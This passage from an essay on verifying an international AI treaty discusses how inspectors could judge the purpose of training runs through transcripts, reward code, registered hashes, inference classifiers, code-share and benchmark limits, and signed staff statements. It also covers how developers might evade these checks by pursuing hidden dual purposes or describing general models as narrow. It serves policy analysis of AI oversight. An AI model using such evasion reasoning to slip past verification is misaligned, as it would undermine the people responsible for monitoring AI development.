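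The larger tests give a verifier another chance. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the most capable models eventually need a lot of compute. He proposes reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that nobody has published or approved. In the example, the new optimizer would appear in the transcript, and a reviewer who knew the field might recognize it as new. But the transcript wouldn't show whether the developer chose it to repair software better or to learn something about training.

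### When the purpose changes later

A developer can also train a model for one purpose and later use it for another. A model has to find a security flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker could use that same ability. The model in the example is small enough to run on a good consumer graphics card. Anyone with a copy can give it new instructions or train it further, and the original transcript will remain accurate.

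Preventing the secret use of approved models for banned purposes requires checks on how people use them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats such use as the hardest violation to defend against. Scher considers running classifiers on all user requests and model answers, but users could disguise their requests, and the method works only on monitored chips. Because inference needs relatively few chips, nearly all chips would have to be monitored for the results to be convincing.

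### Can checkable limits stand in for purpose?

A verifier may not need to know what the training was for. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem because, as Shavit points out, the same types of centrifuge can produce uranium for power stations and for bombs. The inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is without establishing what its owner intends. An AI agreement could similarly set limits that only harmless projects can meet.

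*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. Monitored runs could use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. Scher's later paper adds a possible rule to prevent models that could automate AI research. Computer code could make up at most 5 percent of the training data, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on AI research benchmarks.

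Advance commitments would make these limits harder to evade. Before training, the developer would register its plan and publish hashes of its data, settings and reward code. Scher argues that registration reduces plausible deniability, because forbidden research could then take place only if the authorities had wrongly approved it or the developer had bypassed the process, which would itself be a flagrant violation. The authorities could also keep the commitments and screen the underlying records again years later with better software, so a developer that wanted to disguise its data would have to fool future classifiers too.

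Reward code may be the best evidence of purpose in a transcript, because it specifies which results the developer wanted more of. A reward that depends on whether a repaired program passes its tests fits the declared purpose. If the reward depends on how quickly another neural network learns, then by almost any definition the developer is training its model to do AI research. A developer using reinforcement learning can commit in advance to the reward code and the starting problems, but not to the model's answers.

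This reply is strong against a developer that has to lie about its data or methods, but much weaker against one with a second purpose that the same data and methods serve equally well. The developer in the example could commit to every file, carry out the plan exactly, and produce a transcript with nothing false in it, then use the model to speed up its AI experiments.

The limits also allow more capable models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what takes $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ today. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) warns that better algorithms could let models improve without crossing the thresholds that trigger regulation.

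The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. This raises the original difficulty again, because someone has to judge where the research is leading. Scher and colleagues would enforce this part mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They would also check the monitored training runs for unapproved methods. The software-repair run is too small to need monitoring under the treaty if only the fine-tuning counts towards the threshold.

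### What harmless work would the limits ban?

The effect of the 5 percent limit on code depends on whether it applies to each training run or to all the data behind the finished model. Almost all the fine-tuning data in the example are code, so a per-run limit would ban the software-repair model, which is a useful tool. The 600 million tokens of fine-tuning data are only 0.03 percent of the total, so the model would probably comply with a limit on all the data, provided the public model had been trained on little enough code. But so would a model fine-tuned on the same amount of AI research code, which is the training the rule is meant to prevent.

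A benchmark ceiling has a similar drawback. AI research involves a lot of programming, so a model very good at repairing software may exceed the ceiling even if its developer never intended to use it for research. Lowering the ceiling would catch more of the dangerous models but also ban more useful ones. Shavit notes that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the scale of its training, so there is no principled way to choose such thresholds.

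Compute limits are even less selective. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took an estimated 4 to 5 times $10^{24}$ operations to train, so the draft treaty would have banned both, whatever their developers wanted them for. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice some benefits of AI, because they think the alternative could end in human extinction. For a reader who shares that view, losing some useful models is reasonable, but the loss is much harder to justify if the aim is only to stop a particular kind of misuse.

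Exceptions for specialized systems, such as self-driving cars, are meant to reduce the burden on harmless work. But for each exception, the verifier has to judge whether a system's purpose really is specialized, and a developer has an obvious reason to describe a general model as a narrow one.

A limit does less damage if exceeding it leads to an inspection instead of a ban. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that compute thresholds below the level of the most advanced models may create unnecessary burdens, and suggests that compute may be most useful for initially picking out models to examine more closely. The software-repair model could exceed the limit on code and still be approved after people read the thousand or so flagged examples.

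The inspectors could also look outside the transcript for evidence of intent. Scher's proposals include keeping meeting notes, interviewing researchers, and having at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. He expects such statements to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would be more useful against an ordinary company, where an employee asked to sign a false statement might refuse or report it.
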